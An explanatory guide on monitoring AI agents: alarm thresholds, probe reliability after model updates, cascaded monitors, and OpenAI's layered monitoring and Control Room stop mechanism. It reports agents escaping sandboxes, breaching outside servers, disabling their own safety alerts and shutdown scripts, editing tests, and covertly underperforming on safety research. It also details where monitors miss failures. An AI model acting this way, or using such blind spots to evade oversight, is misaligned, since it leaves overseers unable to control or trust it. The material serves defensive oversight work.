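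A deployer could also decide that monitoring behaviour is enough. The shop's agent does harm mainly through the refunds it pays and the messages it sends, and the shop can check both. The detection rates in *RH-Detect* support this for coding agents too, at least for known kinds of cheating. The argument is weaker for a model that might deliberately do badly on a task.

When the failure is familiar, these positions lead to much the same choice. If a developer has thousands of labelled runs in which an agent did or didn't edit its tests, it can train a linear probe, write instructions for a reviewer model, and compare their errors on new runs. A full account of how the agent cheats would probably change few of the flags. Google DeepMind's results suggest that an interpretable probe may do worse. Explanation is most useful here for checking the training data, as when the SAE exposed the difference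 in brackets.

An alarm is harder to explain when the probe flags a run in which the code passes every test and a reviewer finds nothing wrong. The agent may have cheated in a new way, or it may have honestly described a weakness in the tests. More labelled examples of the old cheats won't show which it did.

Behavioural methods can sometimes explain a model's puzzling behaviour. Google DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The chain of thought suggested that conflicting instructions had confused the model. When the researchers made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. But the investigation depended on readable reasoning, and models such as GPT-6 Astra are writing down less of what an investigator would need.

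Amodei's case for examining a model's internals is stronger here. He describes an exercise in which one group at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw and several teams tried to find it. More than one team succeeded, some using interpretability tools, although he doesn't say how much the tools helped.

The lens has had mixed results in this role. Gurnee and colleagues gave it to an AI investigator that had to judge 18 claims about what a model was computing in six transcripts. In one transcript, the model had seen a scoring rule that rewarded even numbers, and it answered 42 when a user asked for an odd number. The investigator found words such as "reward" and "rejection" in the lens output, but called its evidence about what the model knew "suggestive but far from conclusive". It scored 4.5 out of 10 on that transcript with the lens, and 10 with a tool that turns activations into written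 descriptions. The researchers had used that tool to establish the correct answers, however, so the perfect score is weak evidence of the tool's accuracy.

A developer investigating the unexplained alarm could therefore start with the transcript and a few reruns under changed instructions. If these don't explain it, the words the lens shows at the flagged tokens may suggest what to test next. The developer can then remove the relevant directions and replay the run several times to see whether the behaviour changes. If the explanation holds, the developer knows what to label and can train an ordinary monitor to catch the failure next time.

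## Setting alarm thresholds and keeping them valid

The best alarm threshold for a monitor depends heavily on how rare failures are. Suppose an operator's agents complete a million runs a day, and 100 go off track. A monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 90 of the off-track runs, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 normal runs. Only 90 of its 10,089 alarms are real, so its precision is 0.9%.

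### Why most alarms are false

Bayes' rule, written in terms of odds, shows where this comes from:

odds that a flagged run is off track = odds for any run × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

The odds that any given run is a failure are 100 to 999,900, or 1 to 9,999. An alarm multiplies those odds by 90, which gives about 1 to 111. Even if the monitor caught every failure, an alarm would raise the odds to only 1 to 100. Reducing false alarms helps much more. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, precision would be 8%. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one normal run in 11,000.

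Whether a precision of 0.9% is acceptable depends on how much harm a failure does. If a person spends five minutes on each alarm, a day's alarms take about 840 hours, which is a day's work for more than 100 people. At $5 an alarm, the operator pays about $560 for every failure it catches. That is far too much to recover an $84 refund, but it would be cheap for catching an agent breaking out of its sandbox.

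### Adding a second monitor

The operator can have a second monitor check the first one's alarms before people see them. If the second monitor has the same rates as the first and their errors are independent, it confirms 90% of the 90 real alarms, or 81, and 1% of the 9,999 false ones, or about 100. Precision rises to about 45% and staff have 181 alarms a day to read, but the operator misses nine more failures a day.

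Two monitors' false alarms are independent if a normal run flagged by the first is no more likely than any other normal run to be flagged by the second. This is rarely true, because some normal runs are more likely than others to trigger almost any monitor. A customer may joke about fraud, or an agent may honestly report a weakness in a test. Suppose 2% of normal runs are like this, and each monitor flags 40% of them but only 0.2% of the rest. Each monitor's overall false-alarm rate is still about 1%, but about 8,000 of the first monitor's false alarms now come from these runs, and the second monitor also flags 40% of those.

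| | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two monitors, independent errors | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Two monitors, same difficult cases | 81 | about 3,200 | 2.5% |

Google DeepMind's results suggest that real monitors share difficult cases. On ordinary short requests, Kramár and colleagues' chosen probe wrongly flagged 0.7%, and a reviewer based on Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3%. On harmless questions about cybersecurity, the rates were 6.7% and 14.1%. These averages don't show how often both monitors wrongly flag the same question. An operator can measure this overlap by running both on the same 100,000 normal runs. Both would flag about ten of those runs if their errors were independent, and about 320 if they shared difficult cases as in the example.

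Shared misses do no harm in this arrangement, since a failure that the first monitor misses never reaches the second. They do matter if a flag from either monitor raises an alarm. Two monitors that each miss ten failures in 100 would then together miss one if their errors are independent, but ten if they miss the same failures. In both arrangements, a second monitor is most useful if it reads something different, such as the agent's actions instead of its activations.

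The first monitor in a cascade can also use a looser threshold than it would alone. Suppose it catches 99% of failures and falsely flags 5% of normal runs. If the second monitor's rates stay the same and its errors stay independent of the first's, the pair raises 89 real alarms and 500 false ones. This catches eight more failures but adds 400 false alarms, and the second monitor has to examine about 50,000 runs a day instead of 10,000. Kramár and colleagues save some of that work by immediately flagging requests with very high probe scores and sending only the unclear ones to the reviewer.

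### Estimating what a monitor misses

An operator can estimate how many off-track runs a monitor misses by reviewing a random sample of the runs it didn't flag. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI does this with 5% of the activity that passes its first screen.

With the single monitor from the example, 989,911 runs go unflagged each day, and ten of them are off track. A 5% sample of these unflagged runs has 49,496 runs, with an average of 0.5 off-track runs. On about 60% of days, the sample will contain none (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60).

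Finding none is therefore weak evidence. If the monitor missed M failures, the chance that all of them fell outside the sample is 0.95^M, which drops to about 5% when M reaches 60. So the operator can say with 95% confidence only that the monitor missed no more than about 60 failures that day. The rule of three gives the same result: if n random cases contain no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. Here the limit is 3/49,496, or about 60 of the 989,911 runs. Since the monitor caught 90 failures, its detection rate could be as low as 90/150, or 60%.

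Sampling for longer narrows the range. Over 30 days, the samples would contain about 15 off-track runs. Finding 15 gives an estimate of ten misses a day, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5.6 to 16.5, as long as the rate stays constant all month.

All of this assumes a reviewer that makes no mistakes. People can't realistically read 49,496 runs a day, so another model has to do most of the reading. If that model has a false-alarm rate of 1%, it will flag about 495 normal runs a day for people to check, in a sample that contains half an off-track run on average. If the reviewing model detects only 80% of the monitor's misses, the limit of 60 rises to 75. If it has the same blind spot as the monitor, the estimate won't include failures of that kind.

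The operator might prefer to review runs that scored just below the threshold, where misses are more likely. For about the same effort as a plain random sample, it could read the 40,000 highest-scoring unflagged runs and 1% of the other 950,000. This would probably find more misses. But if the 1% sample contained none, there could still be up to about 300 misses a day among the low-scoring runs. A plain random sample puts a much tighter limit on the number of failures that the monitor scored as safe.

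### Setting a threshold on normal runs

To aim for a false-alarm rate of 1%, an operator scores normal runs that were not used to train the monitor and sets the threshold so that 1% of them exceed it. If there are few runs, the threshold can be too low by chance. Gao's *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* therefore adds a safety margin so that the operator can be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is no higher than the target.

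The arithmetic behind the rule of three gives the smallest set that allows this. The highest threshold the data can support is the highest score among *m* normal runs. If a share *a* of all normal runs exceed some level, the chance that none of the *m* runs exceeds it is (1 − *a*)^*m*. For that chance to be at most 5%, *m* must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *a*).

| Target false-alarm rate | Normal runs needed |
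|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

For about half its alarms to be real, the operator in the example needs a false-alarm rate near 0.01%, and so needs about 30,000 normal runs to set the threshold. Its agents complete that many in less than an hour, but the sample should cover at least a full week. Staff don't need to label every run, because a random 30,000 contain only about three that are off track. But those three may well score among the highest, which would raise the threshold enough for the monitor to miss similar failures. Staff should therefore read the highest-scoring runs and remove any that are off track.

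These numbers are minimums. If the threshold is the single highest score, one odd run can determine how many failures the monitor misses. A larger set of normal cases allows a lower threshold. For a 5% target, Gao's method uses the second-highest score of 100 normal cases, or the 12th-highest of 372. Allowing 5% of the 372 to exceed the threshold would put it at the 19th-highest. The method sets it higher as a safety margin, which usually keeps the real false-alarm rate below the target.

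The normal cases also have to be independent, so 100 conversations from one template provide much less evidence than 100 from different customers. In a test with a web agent that operated customer-management software, Gao had only 23 independent templates for normal runs, too few even for a 10% target. The method set no threshold, so the monitor raised no alarms, which an operator who looked only at false alarms might mistake for success.

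Another mistake is to set the threshold on individual steps when staff review whole runs, because every step adds another chance of a false alarm. With 20 steps per run, independent errors and a 1% false-alarm rate on each step, the operator would get about 182,000 false alarms a day. The operator can avoid this by setting the threshold using the highest score from each normal run.

### High AUROC, weak alarms

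Gao tested monitors at thresholds set this way. Three of the tests had enough normal cases to set a threshold. The first used McKenzie's high-stakes conversations. In the second, monitors predicted whether Llama 3.2 3B was about to refuse a request. The third used AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which an agent reads a tool result with hidden malicious instructions, and monitors predicted whether the agent would obey them. The monitors in the table combine activations with features of the text.

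| Test | AUROC | Detected, 5% setting | False alarms, 5% setting | Detected, 10% setting | False alarms, 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Refusals | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| Hidden instructions | 0.799 | 2.6% | 0.0% | 57.9% | 20.0% |

None of these monitors reached the 80% detection rate that Gao had set in advance as a minimum, partly because the thresholds were strict. The high-stakes test had only 69 normal cases for setting the threshold, so the 5% setting used the highest of their scores and produced just 0.7% false alarms. The refusal test had 372 normal cases, but even without the safety margin, a monitor that used only activations caught just 75% of refusals at the 5% setting. More normal data would probably not have fixed that shortfall.

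Adding activations to text features still raised detection at the 5% setting, from 37.8% to 64.2% on high-stakes conversations and from 61.3% to 71.9% on refusals. Activations added nothing on the hidden instructions. At the 10% setting, the monitors with and without activations made the same decision on all 38 cases where the agent obeyed them.

The earlier example also comes from AgentDojo, where a probe with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of these 38 cases at the 5% setting. That AUROC measures how well the probe ranks single attempts, but each case in the alarm test contained ten attempts at the same task, and an alarm on any normal attempt counted as false. The threshold therefore had to exceed the highest score in nearly every normal case.

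Other monitors on AgentDojo instead raised too many false alarms. Their thresholds were meant to allow a 10% false-alarm rate, but the rates on the test cases were 18.7% to 20.0%. If the test cases had come from the same population as the cases used to set the threshold, the chance of a rate of 18.7% or more would have been less than 0.2%. The test involved different user tasks, and the threshold did not suit them. False alarms can also occur mostly in one group of tasks. At the 5% setting, the text-only monitor's false-alarm rate was 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks involving Slack, where both of its false alarms occurred.

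The AgentDojo results come from one small model and one type of attack, and they cover 38 cases, fewer than the 40 Gao had required in advance. Few real services would count ten attempts as one case. When Gao counted a single attempt per case, the text-only monitor caught 36% at the 5% setting instead of 5%, but that figure is based on only 14 cases.

An operator choosing between monitors should compare their detection rates at a false-alarm rate it can handle. In one of Gao's exploratory tests on refusals, training a monitor for the 10% false-alarm setting reduced its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised its detection rate from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. The same approach failed at the 5% setting. Even a 5% rate would mean 50,000 false alarms a day in the running example, so Gao's results are weak evidence about the much stricter thresholds such an operator would need.

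### What a model update does to a probe

A threshold can stop working when the model changes. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open-weight models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then applied the same probes to updated versions. The four kinds of probe were trained to detect harmful requests, high-stakes requests, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse.

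Five of the 12 updates quantised the model, which means storing its numbers less precisely to reduce the computing resources it needs. The other seven fine-tuned it, or trained it further on new examples, using LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of the whole model. Comparisons across different layers and training samples brought the total to 2,520.

Quantisation did little harm. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of quantisation comparisons and never dropped below 0.70, Duan's limit for a usable probe. After fine-tuning, it fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of comparisons, and about 14% ended up below 0.70. The worst results came from fine-tuning an already quantised model. Merging the add-on matrices into the model's weights instead of keeping them separate made almost no difference.

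Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of comparisons, compared with 8% for refusal probes. Some of the fine-tuning had taught the models to remove personal information, which may have changed what those probes measure. But the refusal probes mostly kept working after fine-tuning that targeted refusals, so the subject of the training does not reliably predict which probes will fail.

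AUROC also understated the damage to alarms. For the high-stakes probes, the median fall in AUROC across all updates was only 0.014, but the median fall in the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate was 11.7 percentage points. Neither measure depends on the old threshold, so both would stay the same if an update added the same amount to every score, even though more normal runs would cross that threshold. An operator should therefore recheck the threshold after quantisation too.

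The damage was partly predictable. Duan trained a program to predict it from facts available before any test of the updated model, such as the type of update and how far apart the two classes were in the original activations. For types of update it had not seen, the program's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the real changes, against 0.58 for the best simple average of past results. For an unseen model the gain was small (0.67 against 0.64), and two models are too few to show how well this would work elsewhere. Duan recommends using the predictions to decide which probes to test first, not to replace testing.

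Most damaged probes were easy to repair, because the model still held the information but in a different arrangement. Suppose a probe reads only the first of two activations, and an update swaps them. A run that used to give (2.0, 0.5) now gives (0.5, 2.0), so the probe's score falls from 2.0 to 0.5. Swapping the numbers back restores the score. To repair a real probe, Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitted a matrix that converts the new activations into the old arrangement.

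In a test of 216 combinations of probe, layer and update, 111 needed repair, and this realignment repaired all of them. A combination counted as repaired if it recovered at least half the lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. That is a lenient standard, but the personal-information probes returned almost exactly to their original level. In a separate check, retraining probes on the new activations also recovered nearly all the lost performance, but retraining requires labels. Realignment needs labelled runs only to confirm that it worked. It also needs the old model's activations, which the operator should save before switching models.

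### Numerical noise

Even an unchanged model doesn't always produce identical activations for the same input. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the result. If a machine kept only four digits, adding 1000 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right would give 1000, because each step rounds back to 1000. But 0.4 + 0.4 + 1000 would give 1001. In a language model, the order can depend on the batch size, the number of requests the hardware processes together.

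In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and tested them with different batch sizes and number formats. The probes detected spam and classified film reviews as positive or not.

The noise had little effect on probes that read only the prompt. About one verdict in 1,300 changed, and accuracy never moved by more than 0.47 percentage points. For probes that read the model's own output, 2.8% of verdicts had changed by the 20th token, because rounding sometimes changed which token the model picked and therefore the text that followed. With the common bfloat16 format, a change of batch size left 25% of outputs on a different token by that point. Only 0.15% of verdicts changed where the tokens matched, compared with 12.9% where they differed.

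Overall accuracy hid most of this. It moved by only 0.31 points at the 20th token because changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out. Khatri therefore recommends counting how many individual verdicts change. Safety probes may be more sensitive than these, since they have to separate harder cases at stricter thresholds.

Because of this noise, an alarm may not recur when staff replay a run, so the operator should save the original text and score with every alarm. Khatri also suggests using software that gives the same results at any batch size, or passing the finished text through the model again under fixed settings before applying the probe.

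The float16 number format caused a much worse failure, because Gemma 3 4B's activations exceeded the largest value it can hold. At three of the four layers tested, all the activations became "not a number". Under the standard rules of computer arithmetic, such a value is never greater than anything, so an alarm that requires a score above a threshold would never go off. An operator should treat an invalid or missing score as an alarm.

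### A maintenance schedule

An operator can't detect every broken monitor from the daily number of alarms. In the running example, this number averages 10,089 and typically varies by about 100 through chance. The operator would immediately notice if the false-alarm rate doubled, but if the detection rate halved, there would be only 45 fewer alarms, which is within the normal variation. The operator therefore also needs to test the monitor regularly on a set of known off-track runs. The set should be as large as possible, since catching 90 out of 100 is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 82% to 95%.

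| Change | What to retest | What to do if the results are worse |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning or a new model version | Detection and false-alarm rates of every monitor, and how much the model reveals in its reasoning | Realign or retrain the probes, revise the reviewer's instructions, then reset all thresholds |
| Quantisation, new hardware or a new number format | False-alarm rate, a smaller set of off-track runs, changed verdicts and invalid scores | Reset the threshold, or return to the old settings |
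| New prompt for the agent | Scores on normal and off-track runs under the new prompt | Reset the threshold, and update the reviewer's policy if the agent's rules have changed |
| New prompt or model for the reviewer | Both error rates on the same labelled runs, and overlap with the other monitors' errors | Revise the prompt, or keep the old reviewer |
| Shift in traffic | False-alarm rate for each type of request, and a larger random sample of unflagged runs | Collect new normal runs, reset the threshold, and add training examples |
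| No known change | Alarm counts and a sample of unflagged runs every day, the off-track set every week | Look for an unannounced change in the model or its inputs |

A prompt change needs a retest because adding a paragraph to the agent's instructions can shift a probe's score on every later token, even if the customer and the agent write the same words.

Drift tests can trigger the retest when traffic shifts. If customers start asking about a new product, for example, staff should first check the false-alarm rate on those requests separately.

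After a model update, recordings from the old model only partly test the monitors. A reviewer can read them as they are, and a probe can score them once the operator has run them through the new model. But the new model may fail in ways the recordings don't show, or explain less of what it is doing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes checks of monitorability during training and before release. Operators without access to training can still try to provoke failures in the new version and add them to the test set.

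Test cases also become outdated. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a newer model may easily recognise that a test is artificial even if it seemed realistic to its predecessor. An operator should therefore replace invented cases with confirmed failures from its own traffic as they come in, and keep some of those failures out of the monitor's training data for later tests.

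## From alarm to response: OpenAI's monitoring system as a worked case

A correct alarm does no good if nobody sees it in time or has the authority to stop the system. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) explains how the company responds to alarms when it trains, evaluates and uses its own models.

OpenAI greatly expanded its monitoring after an incident in July 2026. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, agents running on an internal research model were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. They escaped and coordinated through an improvised message board. They ran code on dozens of servers belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained credentials there. Later they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did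 not affect customer data.

In July, OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors on those evaluations. The 99.9% coverage it had reported in March applied only to internal coding traffic. The share of failures an operator catches is roughly the share of activity it monitors multiplied by the detection rate there. A monitor that covers half the activity and detects 95% of the failures in that half catches about 48% of all failures.

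By October the system covered every reinforcement-learning run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also covered most work with models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, and all internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

### One run through the four layers

In an invented example, OpenAI is evaluating how well an agent repairs software. The agent works in a sandbox, and its instructions rule out internet access. A file it needs is missing, and after several failed attempts it finds a way to request the file from an outside server.

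Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which score the model's internal state while it works. OpenAI tunes them to catch as many cases as possible and accepts the extra false alarms, because a false alarm at this stage leads only to another automatic check. Runs with high scores go to a reviewer model.

OpenAI also forwards a random 5% of unflagged traffic because it is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. This sample can reveal a blind spot that causes repeated misses, but it offers little protection against a one-off failure.

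Training runs for OpenAI's most advanced models and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. NDTV Profit attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes. They could flag too much of this traffic to save any work, or OpenAI may not yet trust them to catch enough off-track behaviour. Either way, the reviewer checks all of this traffic, which takes more work but prevents a probe from wrongly clearing any of it.

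The Layer 1 reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, and checks them for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. It has the same context the agent had when it acted. In the example, it finds the request to the outside server and the reasoning that led to it, and passes the run on as possible unauthorised access.

On the workloads that skip the probes, the reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room in its context window (the limited amount of text a model can consider at once). The timing of these checks depends on what the agent does, so a very long turn delays them. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

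Summaries can also hide a violation. If the agent's summary left out the ban on internet access, a reviewer with the same context might think the request was allowed. Layer 2, an investigating agent, can read the transcripts from all the agent's context windows, find the original instruction and reconstruct the order of events. It can also check the purpose of the evaluation, which matters because breaking into a machine may be part of a cybersecurity test. It can write and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence.

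OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for incidents that may need intervention, such as a sandbox escape. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying. If the agent in the example had tried to reach the server and failed, the security investigator might have closed the case, but the alignment investigator could still have passed it to researchers.

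On sensitive workloads, Layer 3 checks the transcript against network logs and other technical records before deciding whether to alert a person. The agent may have invented a file it claims to have downloaded, or it may have received a copy already stored inside the sandbox. The network logs can show whether a connection left the sandbox. In the example one did, so the case goes to a human responder, along with the evidence the earlier layers collected.

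OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system, as it stood in August, adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

### Alerting a person

Top-priority alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes. The target in August was 30 minutes. Under the August rules, people who receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary are also expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Without a rule like this, a system could keep running for hours while staff discuss an unclear alert.

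False alarms limit when OpenAI can page people, meaning send an alert that demands an immediate response. The arrangements differ by workload:

| Workload | What the reviewer model reads | When an alert can page someone |
|---|---|---|
| Training of the most advanced models | Everything | At any hour |
| Internal Codex use | Everything | Never, because paging is off |
| Other monitored work | What the probes flag, plus 5% of the rest | During working hours |

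Suppose 40 workloads each produce one false top-priority alert every four days. That makes ten a day, about three of them between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. Someone who wakes three times a night for nothing will soon assume the next alarm is false too. OpenAI can avoid this by limiting night-time pages to the workload it worries about most.

The drawback is a slow response elsewhere. The July incident began in an evaluation, and under the rules that Diario TI describes, alerts from evaluations could page staff only during working hours. If an alert about escaped agents came at 7.30 p.m. on a Friday, staff might not see it until 9 a.m. on Monday, more than 61 hours later. OpenAI says it is working on a safeguard that automatically pauses the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. A false alarm at night would then waste some computing time without waking anyone, and a real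 one would lead to a pause before staff returned to work.

OpenAI also monitors some of its customers' tool use on models above its critical cybersecurity threshold. This monitoring can pause a conversation but doesn't routinely send cases to OpenAI staff.

Alarms can affect training decisions as well as single runs. OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag a model during training, and uses the trend when deciding whether to continue, change or pause. In line with its 2025 findings, it doesn't lower the reward for a flagged attempt or remove that attempt from the training data. A developer that continues training when there are few flags and abandons it when there are many may still end up choosing models that are good at avoiding flags, but a few such decisions should have much less effect than a penalty on every flagged attempt.

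### Stopping the run with Control Room

Many teams at OpenAI run research jobs, and their code changes often, so the company did not want to depend on a separate stop mechanism in each job. On 9 November 2026 it announced a central one, Control Room. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

1. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code requests a unique ID from Control Room. A job that involves agents must also have an approved safety case, which is a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the work is safe enough to run.
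2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. To stop the job, a researcher or a monitoring system sends its ID to Control Room with an order to terminate it. The engine then refuses the job's further requests.

The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that a monitor runs during the training of every frontier model and can signal Control Room to stop it without an order from a person.

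Model output stops within 35 seconds of the order to stop. The delay comes from caching. To cope with the volume of requests, the system reuses a recent permission for a short time, so a job can continue until its last permission expires. An agent that writes 100 tokens a second could produce another 3,500 in that time, enough for several commands. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when the shutdown order arrives. If an alert takes 15 minutes and the decision another 30, eliminating those 35 seconds would make the whole response only about 1% faster. The research process may also keep running after it loses access to the model. Programs the agent had already started could continue, and passwords it had stolen would still work, so responders may also need to cut network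 connections and cancel credentials.

If Control Room itself fails, the inference engines refuse all requests until it recovers, which engineers call failing closed. The drawback is that an outage also halts harmless jobs. But if jobs could continue without Control Room, an agent or an attacker could escape its control by crashing it. According to The Insider, this protection already applied to frontier research in November, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system.

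It is too early to judge how well Control Room works in practice. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results, or said how many jobs the system has stopped or how many of those stops were false alarms.

### Evidence that the system works

OpenAI tested the expanded monitoring by replaying the recorded behaviour from July. The new monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. If staff had then taken 30 minutes to decide and used Control Room, they could have stopped the agents about an hour after the escape. This assumes that somebody was on duty to receive the alert.

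OpenAI ran this test itself, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. When the company expanded the monitoring, it also already knew what the agents had done, so a fairer test would use an incident the designers had never seen. Hindsight probably doesn't account for the whole result, though, because even an alert ten hours later would have come some 20 hours before the breach.

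The September incident is better evidence because it was live. A research model in training exploited a configuration error in DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones, to get limited internet access and contact an outside chatbot. According to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports.

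This was a training run, and only alarms from training runs can page staff at any hour, so other workloads may get a slower response. The alarm came after the model had reached the internet, so monitoring did not prevent the breach, but it let people investigate before the run ended.

These two successes don't establish a detection rate. They aren't a random sample of incidents, since OpenAI can't report an incident that nobody noticed. Even if they were, two out of two would be consistent with a true rate as low as about 22% (0.22² ≈ 0.05).

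Diario TI reports that OpenAI's post gives no numerical detection rates. OpenAI does describe tests with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. Monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on GPT-5.6 Terra or GPT-5.6 Luna, though OpenAI says this is partly because it had optimised the instructions for Sol. The comparison helps OpenAI choose a model for its monitors, but it doesn't show how many cases the best monitor missed. Outside researchers have tested the system only as it was before the expansion.

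In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that its monitors did not flag most of the sessions in which Astra quietly underperformed on safety research tasks. Layer 3 can check network logs for traces of a sandbox escape, but deliberately poor work may leave no comparable evidence, so the good results from July's replay and from September probably don't apply to failures of this kind.

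### Keeping the monitor out of the agent's reach

Agents have in some cases weakened their own monitoring, and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for this. Whatever the cause, a monitored system should not control its monitor. An agent with broad permission to edit files and change settings may be able to change the monitor's too, whether by mistake or on purpose.

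The operator should therefore run the monitor under a separate account that the agent can't use. The agent should not be able to change the monitor's instructions, thresholds, logs or alert channel. It also shouldn't control when the monitor runs, which is a good reason for OpenAI's planned checks at fixed intervals. Control Room applies the same principle to stopping a run. The inference engine refuses the job's requests, and the job's own code can't prevent this.

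The operator also needs to notice when a monitor stops working. For example, the monitor could send a signal every minute to a separate service, which pauses the agent if three signals in a row fail to arrive.

### A general response plan

An operator should plan its response before the first serious alarm. The plan below would suit a business such as the online shop, but a developer could use the same levels with different examples.

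| Severity | Example | First response | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The agent gives one customer the wrong delivery date | Correct the mistake and record it | Any service employee |
| Moderate | The agent splits a refund to get round a limit | Block its refund tool and review the run the same day | Any service employee |
| High | The agent uses access that nobody gave it, or repeats a costly error in many conversations | Stop the agent unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false | The person on call, without further approval |
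| Critical | The agent gets out of its sandbox, or its monitoring stops working | Stop the agent at once and page staff at any hour | The monitor itself, or anyone on call |

Staff should rate an incident by the harm it could plausibly have caused. If an agent sends customer records to the wrong address and the message happens to bounce, the incident is still serious.

Pausing a system after an alarm is worthwhile if the probability that the alarm is real, multiplied by the harm a pause would prevent, exceeds the cost of the pause. If a pause costs $2,000 and would prevent $500,000 of harm, that probability only has to be above 0.4%, so even a monitor whose alarms are real just 0.9% of the time would justify a pause. Many people should therefore have permission to stop a system, and nobody should be punished for a reasonable stop that proves unnecessary. The shop also needs a fallback, such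 as sending customers to human staff, or employees may hesitate to switch the agent off.

**What evidence to keep.** The operator should save the following for every serious alarm:

- the full trajectory, including the reasoning if it is available
- the versions and settings of the model and its monitors, with the prompts and the monitors' scores
- tool and network logs, and a list of what the agent had permission to do
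- the time of each alert, decision and action, and who was responsible

The system should record all this continuously, so that nobody has to delay a stop to collect it. OpenAI suggests write-once storage in its September 2026 guidelines for reinforcement-learning training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Nobody can edit a record once it is saved, which protects the evidence from accidental changes and from an agent that tries to hide what it did.

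OpenAI has restarted work in stages after its pauses. With its long-running model, it added new tests and monitoring, then gave staff only limited access at first. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that in August the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while it used smaller runs to test the models' behaviour and the safeguards. After the September incident, it resumed training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the research environment, to find weaknesses before a model in training does.

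An operator could adopt similar conditions. Before a restart, staff should explain the failure and show they have fixed its cause. They should replay the incident, and variations on it, to check that the monitors now catch the failure in time. The system should then return with fewer permissions or a small share of its usual traffic. If nobody can explain the failure, the operator should restart the agent only if a repeat could no longer do serious harm. For example, the shop could let its agent answer questions but leave all refunds to staff.

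Someone outside the team that wants the system back should approve the restart, because that team may be under pressure to meet a deadline. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about whether the protections are sufficient, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee those decisions.

The operator should tell the people affected by the failure. A deployer should also tell the developer, whose other customers may have the same problem. OpenAI also publicly discloses cases under its voluntary reporting framework. A smaller business could start with a shared incident log and a named person who decides which incidents to report.

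The operator should also rehearse the plan by staging alarms, including some at night or on weekends. Staff can time each step, from the first suspicious action to the agent's last output, to see whether the delay comes mainly from the monitor, from paging or from the decision to stop the agent.

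## What developers and deployers can monitor

The shop and the developer of its model each see only part of a failure. When the agent splits an $84 refund in two, the developer can record the activations and reasoning behind that choice, because it runs the model on its own machines. The shop knows two payments left its account, and it can check whether a manager approved them by phone. The table assumes the shop rents a closed model.

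| | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Weights, activations and full reasoning, plus prompts and replies where its data terms allow | Prompts, replies, tool logs, complaints and business outcomes |
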